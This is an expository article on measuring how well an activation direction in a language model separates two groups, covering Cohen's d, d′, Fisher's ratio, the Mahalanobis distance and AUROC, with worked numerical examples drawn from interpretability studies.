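# Measuring how well an activation direction separates two groups: the projection gap in pooled standard deviations

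## Activations, directions and projections

The projection gap in pooled standard deviations measures how well a direction in a neural network's internal state separates two groups of inputs. The groups might be true and false statements, or requests that a chatbot refuses and requests that it answers. Researchers compute each input's position along the direction, then divide the distance between the two group averages by the typical spread within a group. Statisticians call this ratio Cohen's d. Language model researchers use it to check claims that a network has a "truth direction" or a "refusal direction".

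### From a sentence to a point

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers from a lookup table. Each layer in turn computes a correction from the token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, and adds it to the token's list. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the state after a given layer as the entry from the lookup table plus the output of every block of the network up to that point. This sum, at one layer and one token position, is an activation.

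The model's designers choose the length of the list, which is normally the same at every layer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model used in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each. One vector has to carry whatever later layers will need about the text so far, such as its grammar, topic and tone. A model must keep track of more features than the vector has coordinates. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, networks do this by giving features overlapping directions. A single coordinate therefore seldom has a clear meaning of its own.

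A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a set of inputs gives a cloud of points. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B short statements about cities, half of them true ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine") and half false ("The city of Baghdad is in China"). They recorded one activation per statement, at layer 15, over the full stop. They then plotted the activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The true and false statements formed separate clouds.

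Marks and Tegmark had experimental evidence for looking at the full stop. They had copied activations from a run on a true statement ("Toronto is in Canada") into a run on a false one ("Chicago is in Canada"), one layer and position at a time, and noted where the swap pushed the model's output towards TRUE. The end of the statement was one such place. When they recorded activations at the last word instead of the punctuation, the statements in the plot sometimes clustered by that word, with one cluster for all those ending in "China", whether true or not.

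### A concept as a direction

If the true cloud is to one side of the false cloud, then the change from false to true looks like a step in one direction. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this idea. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper in which Elhage and colleagues held that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to earlier work on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matches the step from "man" to "woman".

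The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis covers all features, but it has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version covers only some features, so it is much harder to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only relative to a model, a layer, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Their survey gives the example of a small network that had learned to play Othello. Linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when researchers labelled the discs black and white, but 99% when they relabelled the same discs "mine" and "yours". The dataset also matters. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction separating true from false versions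 of the same statements with "not" added.

### Reading a direction and adding it

A direction, strictly, is a vector of length 1, so the squares of its coordinates add up to 1. To find how far an activation h lies along a direction v, multiply the matching coordinates and add the products:

v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

This dot product is the projection of h onto v. For example, in a toy network whose activations have three coordinates, if v = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and h = (4, −1, 1), the projection is 8/3 − 1/3 + 2/3 = 3. A perpendicular from the point h meets the line along v three units from the origin. The projection leaves out the part of h that is perpendicular to v.

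A researcher who computes this number in order to detect a concept is using v as a probe. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, distinguish the probe's score, which belongs to one prompt at one token, from its accuracy, which belongs to a whole set of labelled examples. Both leave the model as it was. A researcher can also add a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is running:

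h → h + a v

Adding a·v to an activation uses the direction v as a steering vector. The addition raises the projection by exactly a, since v · v = 1, and later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation. Braun did this at layer 13, at every step of text generation. The same direction can be used for both reading and steering. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the fact that someone is testing them, uses the unit vector for reading and a rescaled copy for steering. Only experiments can show whether success in one role predicts success in the other.

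### Three ways to obtain a direction

Directions usually come from labelled examples. The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Average the activations of the true statements to get μ₁ and those of the false statements to get μ₀, subtract, and divide by the length of the result:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

With μ₁ = (3, 1, 2) and μ₀ = (1, 0, 0), the difference is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. Dividing the difference by 3 gives the direction in the toy example. The two means project to about 3.67 and 0.67, so the activation that projected to 3 is closer to the mean of the true group.

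Marks and Tegmark introduced this as a probe for truth in 2023 and called it mass-mean probing. They credit Kenneth Li and colleagues with using the same shift earlier as an intervention. The method needs no optimisation and remains standard. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses it to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones, and *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) uses it to tell reasoning tasks from factual recall. Sadeghi and Becker note that, apart from its length, the resulting vector is the same as the one used in contrastive activation addition (the steering method that Braun studied) and the direction that other researchers have linked to refusal.

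Logistic regression fits a classifier instead. It assigns each activation a probability of being true,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

and adjusts the vector w and the constant b until the cross-entropy loss is as small as possible. With y = 1 for true examples and y = 0 for false ones, that loss is

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which grows large when the classifier is confident and wrong. The direction is w, scaled to length 1. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, some flat boundary will usually divide the training examples perfectly. The loss then keeps falling as w grows longer, and without a penalty on its length, w turns towards the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. A handful of borderline cases then fixes the direction, whereas every example counts towards a mean.

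Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1936, starts from the difference in means and corrects it for the shape of the clouds. The shape enters through the pooled covariance matrix C, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together within a group:

C = [sum over all n examples of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ] / (n − 2)

Here μ is the mean of the group to which the example belongs. The direction, again scaled to length 1, is

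w ∝ C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

This direction gives the largest ratio of between-group variance to within-group variance in the projections. C has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates, so Sadeghi and Becker invert C + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A small λ keeps most of the correction for shape, and increasing λ moves the direction toward the plain difference in means.

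### Why the three disagree

The mean of a list is its sum divided by the number of entries. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and its square is the variance. The normal distribution is the symmetric bell curve in which about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

Suppose two clouds of points in a plane are each elongated toward the northeast, with a standard deviation of 3 along their length and 1 across their width. The centre of the true cloud is three units due east of the centre of the false one, so the difference in means points due east. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 2.24 in that direction, because its long axis lies at 45 degrees to it. The gap of 3 is only 1.3 times that standard deviation, so the clouds overlap heavily when projected onto the difference in means.

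Linear discriminant analysis turns the axis about 39 degrees towards the south. The gap shrinks to 2.34, but the standard deviation falls to 1.05, so the gap is now 2.2 standard deviations. Turning the axis 45 degrees, straight across the cigar-shaped clouds, would reduce the standard deviation to 1 and the gap to 2.12, giving a slightly lower ratio of 2.12. If the clouds were round and equally wide, C would be a multiple of the identity matrix and turning the axis would not improve the ratio. Marks and Tegmark proved that, for normal clouds with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the same direction as linear discriminant analysis given unlimited data.

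Marks and Tegmark argued against treating the tilted axis as the truth direction, even though it separates the groups better. Suppose truth runs due east, and the northeast slant comes from a second feature that varies among true and false statements alike. The classifier's axis tilts south to cancel the second feature, so it no longer points in the direction of truth, while the difference in means still does. On the map, following the tilted axis from the centre of the false cloud until you are three units further east leaves you 2.4 units south of the true centre. The argument requires the second feature to be equally common in both groups. If true statements have more of it, the difference in means slants towards it too.

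The effect is large in real activations. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters each. They scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept projects higher than a random example without it. The best directions with a covariance correction reached 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means.

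*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests all three recipes on Llama-3.1-8B, predicting whether the model will obey the developer's instructions or the user's when the two conflict. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, peaked at 0.81 for the difference in means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the version with the inverse covariance. The three directions had little in common, as measured by the cosine between each pair. This is the dot product of the two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine, averaged over layers and ignoring sign, was 0.02 between the difference in means and the inverse-covariance direction, 0.07 between the difference in means and logistic regression, and 0.30 between logistic regression and the inverse-covariance direction. Several nearly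 perpendicular directions can thus separate the same two groups, so good separation along one of them is weak evidence that it is *the* direction of the concept.

### What the projections leave open

A raw gap between projections is hard to interpret on its own because activations have no common unit. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average within-group variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in the LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in the Gemma model, so the typical standard deviation was roughly 0.1 in LLaMA and 63 to 84 in Gemma. A gap of 3 would be about 30 typical standard deviations in LLaMA but less than 0.05 in Gemma, which is why researchers usually divide the gap by the standard deviation.

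The measurement also depends on which examples the researcher projects. It is in-sample when it uses the examples that produced the direction, and held-out when it uses examples that had no part in producing or choosing it. A direction with thousands of coordinates can fit chance features of its own sample, so the two measurements can differ. When Marks and Tegmark tested a probe on the dataset it came from, they computed the direction on a random 80% of the statements and measured accuracy on the other 20%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* separated the examples more strictly, computing the direction from 16 pairs of prompts and testing it on four datasets that contained none of those prompts. Braun measured the effect of steering on 500 held-out prompts, but he measured the separation of the two groups in-sample, on the training activations from which he had computed the vector.

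A researcher with a few hundred labelled sentences can compute a direction, two lists of projections and the gap between their means. To judge how well the direction separates the two groups, the researcher also needs to measure how much the projections vary within each group.

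## The separation score and its relatives

The separation score divides the projection gap by the typical spread within a group. Suppose n₁ positive examples have a mean projection of m₁, and n₀ negative examples have a mean projection of m₀. The projection gap is m₁ − m₀. The variance of the positive group is

s₁² = Σ(x − m₁)² / (n₁ − 1),

where the sum covers every projection x in the group. The variance of the negative group, s₀², follows the same pattern. The divisor is n₁ − 1 instead of n₁ because m₁ comes from the same examples. Projections sit slightly closer to their own sample mean than to the true mean, so the sum of squares comes out too small, and the smaller divisor corrects this on average.

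The pooled variance is a weighted average of the two variances, with the same divisors as weights:

s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

A group of 500 therefore counts for about ten times as much as a group of 50. The square root, s, is the pooled standard deviation, and the separation score is

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher takes a direction from an earlier experiment and projects ten new examples onto it. The positive examples project to 4.1, 5.0, 5.9, 4.6 and 5.4, with a mean of 5.0. The negative examples project to 1.8, 2.9, 3.1, 2.2 and 2.5, with a mean of 2.5. The projection gap is 5.0 − 2.5 = 2.5.

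The squared distances from the group mean add up to 1.94 for the positive examples and 1.10 for the negative ones. Dividing each sum by 4 gives variances of 0.485 and 0.275. The groups are the same size, so the pooled variance is the average of the two, 0.38. The pooled standard deviation is about 0.616, and d = 2.5 / 0.616, or about 4.1.

This score depends on how the code computes the standard deviation. NumPy, a common Python library for numerical work, divides by n by default, which would give a pooled standard deviation of 0.55 and a score of 4.5. With hundreds of examples per group, the difference is negligible.

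The sign of the gap is also worth keeping. On the examples that produced a difference-in-means direction, the gap is always positive, because it equals the distance between the two means. On new examples it can be negative, meaning the positive group projects lower than the negative one. Taking the absolute value of the gap, as Braun does, would make this reversal look like good separation.

### Changing the units

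Activations differ in scale between layers and between models. Dividing the gap by the pooled standard deviation removes the scale. If every projection x becomes a + bx, with b positive, the constant a cancels in the difference between the means, and b multiplies both the gap and the standard deviation, so d doesn't change. For example, multiplying the ten projections by 100 and adding 7 gives a gap of 250 and a pooled standard deviation of about 62, and d is still 4.1.

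Braun's plots show how arbitrary the raw gap is. To compare 36 kinds of behaviour on one axis, he gave each activation h the coordinate

κ = 2(h − μ) · (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²,

where μ is the midpoint between the two group means. The negative mean is then always at −1 and the positive mean at +1, so the gap is 2 for every behaviour, including those whose groups overlap almost completely. Only the spread of the points around −1 and +1 differs between behaviours, and the score depends on that spread.

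Rescaling coordinates separately can change d. Some researchers standardise activations, dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation before they compute a direction. The score stays the same if they convert the old direction to the new units, but a difference in means computed from the rescaled activations will usually point in a different direction. For the two elongated clouds in the previous section, which are three times as long as they are wide, the difference-in-means direction has a score of 1.3. Dividing the lengthwise coordinate by 3 makes the clouds round, and the new difference in means has a score of 2.2. Because the same examples can give different scores, a report of d should state any rescaling done beforehand.

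### Where the score came from

The ratio is much older than its use on neural networks. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, worked with the lengths and widths of petals and sepals on iris flowers, 50 from each of three species. He wanted the weighted sum of the four measurements that would maximise the ratio of "the difference between the specific means to the standard deviation within species", where "specific means" are the means of the species (quoted in Mardia (2023), *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*). This ratio is d, and the four weights define a direction in four-dimensional space, so linear discriminant analysis began as a search for the direction with the largest separation score.

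Signal detection theory arrived at a similar number in the 1950s. In a typical experiment, a listener has to decide whether a burst of noise contains a faint tone. The theory assumes that each burst produces some internal quantity in the listener, which is larger on average when the tone is present. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Experimenters cannot observe the internal quantity, so they infer d′ from how often the listener reports a tone correctly and how often falsely. Researchers who study a neural network can read the projections directly and calculate d′ from them. The formula in Braun's thesis is

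d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √[½(s₁² + s₀²)].

This version gives the two variances equal weight, whatever the sizes of the groups. d and d′ have the same magnitude when the groups are the same size, as in the ten-number example, or when their variances are equal. Otherwise they can differ a great deal. Suppose a dataset has 900 negative examples with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 positive examples with a standard deviation of 3, and the gap is 3. The pooled variance gives more weight to the larger group, which has the smaller spread, and d is 2.2. If the dataset had 100 negative and 900 positive examples with the same means and spreads, d would be 1.0. In both cases d′ is 1.3. When the groups differ in size, d therefore depends partly on how many examples of each kind the researcher happened to collect. Reporting both standard deviations alongside d lets readers work out either version.

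The psychologist Jacob Cohen brought d into common use. He was compiling tables to show researchers how many subjects they needed, and he could not include a separate column for every scale of measurement, so he needed a measure that worked across scales. Suppose two religious groups differ by ten points in their attitude to the United Nations. Whether that difference is large depends on the questionnaire. If the standard deviation within each group is 100 points, d is 0.1, and if it is 5 points, d is 2. Cohen defined d for two populations with the same standard deviation, so his definition did not require a choice between pooled and equal weights.

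Authors have never agreed on names for these scores. A statistics page titled *Alternative Approaches to Interpreting Effect size* calls the number of standard deviations between two means "Cohen's d′", while other authors use d′ for a score based on the differences within matched pairs. To compare scores from two papers, readers need to check the denominators.

### Fisher's ratio and the t statistic

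Papers on activations often report Fisher's ratio instead of d. Along a single line it is the squared gap divided by the sum of the two variances:

F = (m₁ − m₀)² / (s₁² + s₀²)

The squared denominator of d′ is half the sum of the two groups' variances, so Fisher's ratio F equals d′² / 2. In the worked example, F = 6.25 / 0.76, or about 8.2, which matches 4.06² / 2. The two scores rank directions identically, but differences look bigger in Fisher's ratio because doubling the gap quadruples it.

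Several other quantities are also called Fisher's ratio. The form that Mardia gives, which also works for more than two groups, uses sums of squares instead of variances. For the ten projections, the sum of squares is 15.6 between groups and 3.04 within groups, so the ratio is 5.1. A third version divides the variance of the group means by the variance within groups. With two equal groups, each group mean is half the gap from the overall mean, so this version equals d² / 4, or 4.1 in the example. A Fisher's ratio of 4 can correspond to a d of 2.8 or 4, depending on the formula.

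The t statistic uses the same gap and the same pooled standard deviation, but it answers a different question. It measures how large the gap is compared with the error in estimating it, and that error shrinks as the sample grows:

t = (m₁ − m₀) / [s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)] = d √[n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)]

For two groups of five, the square root is 1.58 and t is 6.4. With 500 examples in each group and the same means and spread, t would be 64, while d would still be 4.1. A large sample can also produce a large t when the groups hardly differ. With 5,000 examples per group, a d of 0.1 gives a t of 5. If the population means were equal, a t at least that far from zero would occur by chance less than once in a million times. The two sets of projections would still overlap almost completely. A tiny p-value is therefore good evidence that the mean projections differ, but not that the direction separates the groups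 well.

### Dividing by the wrong spread

It is easy to divide by the wrong standard deviation. A researcher who puts all the projections in one array and computes a single standard deviation gets the spread of both groups together, which includes the gap itself. Suppose the groups are equally large. Each group mean is then half a gap from the overall mean, so for large samples

total variance = s² + (m₁ − m₀)² / 4.

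Dividing the gap by the square root of this total gives

(m₁ − m₀) / √[s² + (m₁ − m₀)² / 4] = d / √(1 + d²/4).

The ratio is close to d when d is small. As d grows, the gap makes up more of the denominator, and the ratio approaches 2 from below.

| True d | Gap divided by the SD of all points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.96 |

In the worked example, the ten projections together have a standard deviation of 1.44, so the mistaken score is 1.7 instead of 4.1. The error matters most when a researcher compares directions that separate the groups well, because directions with a d of 4 and a d of 10 get almost the same mistaken score.

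With groups of equal size, the mistaken ratio cannot exceed 2 because it is twice the correlation r between the projection and the group label (coded as 0 or 1), and a correlation cannot exceed 1. The textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* distinguishes the d family of measures, which compare a difference with a standard deviation, from the r family, which describe how much of the total variance group membership explains. The mistaken ratio is a legitimate measure from the r family under the wrong name. Readers who suspect the mistake in a paper with equal groups can convert the published ratio q to d with d = q / √(1 − q²/4), or rule the mistake out if the published score is above 2. The ceiling is higher with unequal groups, reaching 3.3 when one group makes up a tenth of the data.

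Matched pairs can lead to the opposite error. Many datasets for finding directions consist of pairs, such as the same question with two different answers. One can then divide the mean difference in projection within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. If the ten projections are paired in the order listed (4.1 with 1.8, 5.0 with 2.9, and so on), the differences are 2.3, 2.1, 2.8, 2.4 and 2.9. Their mean is again 2.5, but their standard deviation is only 0.34, so the ratio is 7.4.

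The ratio is higher because the members of a pair resemble each other. If a question about geography raises the projections of both its answers, subtraction removes that shared shift. For two groups with equal variances and a correlation of r between partners, the paired score is d / √[2(1 − r)], so a correlation of 0.9 makes it more than twice d. The paired score is a sensible measure of how consistently changing the answer moves the projection, but it overstates how well the direction would sort single examples, which have no partner to subtract.

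### The largest score any direction can reach

All the scores so far measure separation along a single direction in activation space. Other scores describe the two groups of activations as a whole, and researchers sometimes quote them as if they were interchangeable with d.

The Mahalanobis distance is the closest relative. Write δ for μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the mean activations, and C for the pooled covariance matrix from the previous section. The projection gap along a direction v is v · δ, and the pooled variance of the projections is vᵀCv, so

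d(v) = v · δ / √(vᵀCv).

To find the best direction, stretch the space so that both clouds become round, by multiplying every activation by C^(−1/2). In the stretched space, the difference between the means becomes C^(−1/2)δ. Since v · δ equals C^(1/2)v · C^(−1/2)δ, and √(vᵀCv) is the length of C^(1/2)v, the score d(v) is the length of the part of C^(−1/2)δ that lies along C^(1/2)v. No part can be longer than the whole vector, so

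d(v) ≤ √(δᵀC⁻¹δ) = D.

D is the Mahalanobis distance. The separation score equals D only when v is a positive multiple of C⁻¹δ, the direction given by linear discriminant analysis. For the two elongated clouds, D is 2.2, while the score along the difference in means is 1.3.

In *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, Fisher (1938) related this distance to his own work. P. C. Mahalanobis had been developing it since 1927, and Harold Hotelling had published a significance test for several measurements at once in 1931. Hotelling's T² equals D² multiplied by n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀), the same factor that turns d² into t². Mahalanobis divided his squared distance by the number of measurements, a convention that later authors dropped. For *Iris setosa* and *Iris versicolor*, the figures Fisher printed correspond to a D of about 10 in the modern convention, so the best weighted sum of the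 four measurements puts the two species about ten standard deviations apart.

Fisher separated the problem of distance from the problem of direction. He described his discriminant function as a unit vector that points from one population towards the other, and noted that Hotelling's T contains no information about where that vector points. Neither does the Mahalanobis distance D. A large D shows that some direction separates the groups, but a researcher who claims that a particular direction represents truth needs the value of d along that direction. D is useful as an upper limit on d. In the example with the elongated clouds, d along the difference in means is 60% of that limit.

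How far the difference in means can fall short of the best direction depends on the shape of the clouds. For round clouds it is the best direction, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* points out that it stays close to the best as long as the condition number (the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest) is not too high. Kantorovich's inequality guarantees that, for a condition number of k, the difference in means achieves at least 2√k / (1 + k) of the Mahalanobis distance. The elongated clouds have variances of 9 and 1, so k is 9 and the guaranteed minimum is 60%, which is exactly what the difference in means achieves for them. With a condition number of 1,000, the minimum falls to 6%.

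The same paper works with a regularised version of the squared distance,

R(γ) = δᵀ(C + γI)⁻¹δ,

where γI keeps the matrix invertible, as λI did in the previous section. Unlike d, this score depends on the units. If γ is much larger than the variances in C, then R(γ) is roughly ‖δ‖² / γ, which is the raw squared distance between the means in arbitrary units. A γ of 1 would swamp a typical variance in Sadeghi and Becker's LLaMA model and hardly affect one in their Gemma model, so regularised scores are comparable across models only if γ changes with the scale of the activations.

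### Scores that count every coordinate

The trace ratio avoids the inverse altogether. The trace of a covariance matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the variances of the separate coordinates. With C₁ and C₀ as the covariance matrices of the two groups, the ratio is

‖δ‖² / (tr C₁ + tr C₀).

The trace ratio resembles Fisher's ratio, and some steering studies use it in that role, but its denominator includes the spread in every coordinate, even those unrelated to the difference between the groups. Suppose both groups form round clouds with variance σ² in each of p coordinates. Along the difference in means δ, the separation score is d = ‖δ‖ / σ. The traces of the two covariance matrices add up to 2pσ², so the trace ratio is d² / (2p). With a d of 4, the ratio is 8 in one dimension and about 0.002 in 4,096 dimensions, although the direction separates the groups equally well.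 A low trace ratio is therefore normal in a large network, and values from models of different widths are not comparable.

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, uses a close variant to follow how a concept takes shape from layer to layer. He studied seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment, in 35 language models. At each layer l he computed

S(l) = ‖δ‖ / √[½(tr C₁ + tr C₀)],

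which is the square root of twice the trace ratio. For round clouds it equals d / √p. Henry's zones are the stretches of layers around each peak in the curve of S(l), and he found an average of 2.2 of them per concept in each model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the curve for temporal order has one peak at layer 4 and another at layer 12.

Henry normalises the distance because activations are more spread out at some layers than at others, so the raw distance between the means would be misleading. He chose the trace over the full covariance matrix because the Mahalanobis distance requires inverting that matrix, which is unstable in thousands of dimensions without regularisation. S(l) also needs no training. However, Henry warns that it is not Fisher's criterion and may not track linear separability. Two layers can have the same S(l) even though the best possible classifier makes many more errors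 at one than at the other.

Two hypothetical layers, each with coordinates x and y, show how this happens. At both layers, the group means are 3 units apart along x and equal along y. At the first layer, each group has a variance of 1 along x and 9 along y. At the second, these variances are swapped. The total variance is 10 at both layers, so S is 0.95 at both. The best direction is along x in each case, but its d is 3 at the first layer and only 1 at the second. If the means at the second layer were 3.5 units apart, S would be higher there (1.11) than at the first layer, even though the best d would be far lower (1.17).

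Real activations are prone to this problem. Henry notes that a few "rogue" dimensions hold much of the total variance in language models. If these dimensions have nothing to do with the concept, S(l) can rise at a layer just because their variance shrinks there, while the separation along the concept's own direction stays the same. A peak in S(l) is therefore a reason to examine that layer more closely. Computing d there, along a stated direction, would show whether the groups are further apart in standard deviations.

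Henry also reports the share of total variance, across both groups combined, that lies along the first principal component. When this share is high and S(l) is low, the activations vary mostly along a direction that does not distinguish the groups. The cosine between the first principal component and the difference in means would test this more directly.

Lin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *EMOTION2SKILL*, found a mismatch between classification accuracy and the ratio of the variance between emotions to the variance within them. They had Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, write 100 short stories for each of 27 emotions and computed one direction per emotion from the activations. They then tried to classify the examples in a labelled dataset by choosing the emotion whose direction had the highest cosine with each activation. Random guessing would have been right 8.2% of the time.

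| Layer | Between-group / within-group variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.52 | 21.7% |
| 22 | 1.21 | 30.5% |
| 24 | 2.08 | 37.2% |

Both measures were highest at layer 24, but from layer 20 to layer 22 the ratio fell while accuracy rose by almost nine percentage points. Lin and colleagues chose their layer by accuracy and used the ratio as a diagnostic. The mismatch may arise partly because a single ratio summarises 27 groups. Moving joy further from anger raises the variance between groups but doesn't help distinguish anger from annoyance, and Lin and colleagues found that those two overlapped even at the best layer. The classifier also used cosines, which don't depend on the length of an activation, whereas variances do.

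## What a given score says about overlap and errors

When the separation score d is 2, the group means are two standard deviations apart. Using the direction as a detector also requires knowing what fraction of examples it would misclassify. If the projections in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, that fraction depends only on d.

### From d to error rates

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98. We measure all distances in standard deviations, so each group has a variance of 1, and place the negative group's mean at 0 and the positive group's mean at d.

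To find AUROC, subtract the projection of a random negative example from that of a random positive one. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, and here it has a mean of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. It is above zero with probability

AUROC = Φ(d / √2).

Now put a threshold halfway between the means, at d/2, and classify everything above it as positive. A positive example lies above the threshold with probability Φ(d/2), and a negative example lies below it with the same probability. Whatever the proportions of the two groups,

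midpoint accuracy = Φ(d/2).

The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both bell curves at once. The curves cross at the midpoint. To the left of it the positive curve is the lower one, and the area beneath it is Φ(−d/2). To the right the negative curve is lower, with the same area, so

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2),

which is twice the error rate at the midpoint.

| d | AUROC | Midpoint accuracy | Overlap |
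|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 69% | 62% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 84% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 93% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 98% | 5% |

An AUROC can also be converted back to d. Sadeghi and Becker's AUROCs of 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means correspond to a d of about 0.4 to 1.7, and their AUROCs of 0.96–0.98 for the best directions with a covariance correction correspond to a d of about 2.5 to 2.9.

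### Why a "large" effect makes a poor detector

Cohen called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. According to *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d*, these thresholds are based on the percentage overlap of two distributions, and this rationale becomes unclear when the groups differ radically in size. Cohen offered the thresholds for behavioural science and recommended them only where researchers had no better basis for judging an effect.

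Research on language models still uses these labels. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) lists a d above 0.8 as large and one above 1.5 as very large. At 0.8, where "large" begins, the two groups still overlap by 69%, and a midpoint threshold classifies 66% of examples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 95% of the positive examples also flags 80% of the negative ones.

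An effect of 0.8 can be valuable in a medical trial because an average improvement adds up over many patients. But a detector has to classify each input, so a difference between averages is not enough.

### What d adds when AUROC is close to 1

AUROC stops distinguishing between directions once the groups are far apart. With 500 examples per group, it is computed over 250,000 cross-group pairs. At a d of 8, the expected number of pairs in the wrong order is about 0.002, so the measured AUROC will almost certainly be exactly 1, as it will at a d of 12.

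The separation score keeps rising because it also reflects the margin between the groups. Suppose new negative examples project two standard deviations higher than the old ones, perhaps because they are in another language. If the detector's threshold stays at the old midpoint, a direction with a d of 4 misclassifies half of the new negatives, while one with a d of 8 misclassifies about 2%.

Braun plotted two datasets, one easy to steer and one hard to steer, along the directions that linear discriminant analysis found for them. The positive and negative groups did not overlap in either plot, so AUROC would be 1 for both, but d′ was lower for the hard-to-steer dataset. The lack of overlap is expected, because Braun fitted each direction to the same 1,000 activations shown in its plot, and each activation has 4,096 coordinates.

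Error rates inferred from very high scores are unreliable. Under the normal model, a d of 10 implies that a threshold midway between the group means misclassifies about one example in 3.5 million, a rate that a sample of 1,000 projections cannot confirm.

### Groups with unequal spread

The conversions above fail when one group is more spread out than the other. The dataset from the previous section has 900 negative examples (standard deviation 1) and 100 positive examples (standard deviation 3). The gap is 3 and the pooled d is 2.24, which would imply an AUROC of 0.94. But the difference between a random positive and a random negative projection has a mean of 3 and a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, so for normal groups the true AUROC is Φ(3/√10), or 0.83.

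The correct conversion uses d′, which is 1.34 here:

AUROC = Φ[(m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²)] = Φ(d′ / √2)

*Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives this result for comparing people with and without a medical condition. It calls the score Cohen's d and gives its units as pooled standard deviations, but its formula weights the two variances equally, so the score is d′ in the terms used here. In signal detection, *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* recommends AUROC for comparing observers because AUROC accounts for unequal variances.

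Using d′ corrects the AUROC estimate but not the accuracy estimate. With a threshold at the midpoint, 1.5, 93% of the negative examples fall on the correct side but only 69% of the positive ones do, an average of 81%. The formula Φ(d/2) would give 87% from the pooled d and 75% from d′. When the spreads differ, it is better to compute each group's error rate separately.

Yeom and colleagues' data also appear to have unequal spreads, although they measured probabilities instead of projections. They studied questions on which Qwen3.5-9B gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2. The model answered correctly in 840 cases, and in 128 it started its reply with a token that did not belong to the right answer. For each case they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any single way of beginning the right answer. The mean was 0.26 for the 128 cases and 0.78 for the 840, with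 a d of 2.98.

If the two spreads were equal, this d would correspond to a t statistic of about 31. Yeom and colleagues reported 47.6 for Welch's version of t, which allows the variances to differ by dividing the gap by √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀). If they weighted the variances by group size, the two results together imply standard deviations of about 0.10 for the failures and 0.18 for the correct answers. d′ would then be about 3.5, higher than the pooled d because the larger group has the wider spread.

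### Clusters and outliers

A group's mean and standard deviation also don't fully describe the shape of its distribution. Suppose six negative examples project to 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and six positive examples project to 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13. The gap is 5, the pooled standard deviation is 4.05, and d is 1.2. The formula that assumes normal distributions converts this to an AUROC of 0.81. Counting the pairs directly, with half a point for each tie, gives 27 out of 36, or 0.75.

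A histogram shows a pattern that neither figure captures. Three positive examples lie in the middle of the negative group, and the other three lie about ten units above it. Computed separately, d is 7.6 for the upper cluster and 0 for the lower one. The direction perfectly separates one kind of positive example from the negative group but does not separate the other kind at all. The researcher can find out how the two kinds differ by reading the examples in each cluster.

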